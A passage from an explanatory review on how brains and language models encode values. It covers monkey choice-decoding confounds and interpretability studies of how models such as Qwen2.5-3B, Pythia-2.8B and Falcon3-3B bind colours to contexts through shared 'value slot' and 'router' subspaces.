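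Another possible explanation is that the decoder may have learned to read the planned eye movement. The researchers trained it only on trials in which the monkey chose the better offer, so the better side was always the side the monkey was about to look at. On a bad choice, the plan points to the worse side, and the decoder would be wrong even if the brain had stored both values correctly. This would also explain why only the decoder for sides was affected.

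Activity patterns for two high offers or two low offers were harder to tell apart than patterns for one high and one low offer. In a third test, which used behaviour alone, the monkeys also chose the worse offer more often when both were high or both were low, even when the difference in value was the same. This agrees with the theory, but monkeys might also judge differences less accurately at the extremes of the scale for other reasons.

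### A code reused across items

Language models can also use the same code for the values of different items while keeping separate information about which value to read. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied texts in which one object has two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting, so the model has to bind each colour to its context. Other texts contrasted reality with a belief, a memory or a hypothetical situation.

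They distinguish a "value slot", which contains the colour, from a "router", which selects the context to read from. They cite their companion study on beliefs and reality, which fitted subspaces at two tokens. At the token for the value, a subspace fitted to control answers about a belief also changed answers about reality, by 89 to 95% of the maximum possible change. At the token where the question selects a context, the subspace for either one had much less effect on answers about the other, and the largest principal cosine between the two subspaces was only 0.19 to 0.28.

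The router is also partly shared across kinds of context. Steele and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace that makes the model answer with the colour from one kind of imagined context, then applied it to other kinds. Transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B, on a scale where a random subspace scores 0 and a subspace fitted to the new kind of context scores 1. They had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, and individual runs in Qwen and Falcon3 fell slightly below that.

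Partial overlap between the subspaces for two items' values can be useful to a network. The shared directions may encode value the same way for both items, while the remaining directions may record which item it belongs to. Overlap could also come from poor separation, with each item's value distorting the other's. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can fit a probe or a swap to one item and test it on the other, then edit one item's value and check that the other's doesn't change. A reused code should pass both tests, although the edit may need an oblique swap to avoid the shared directions.
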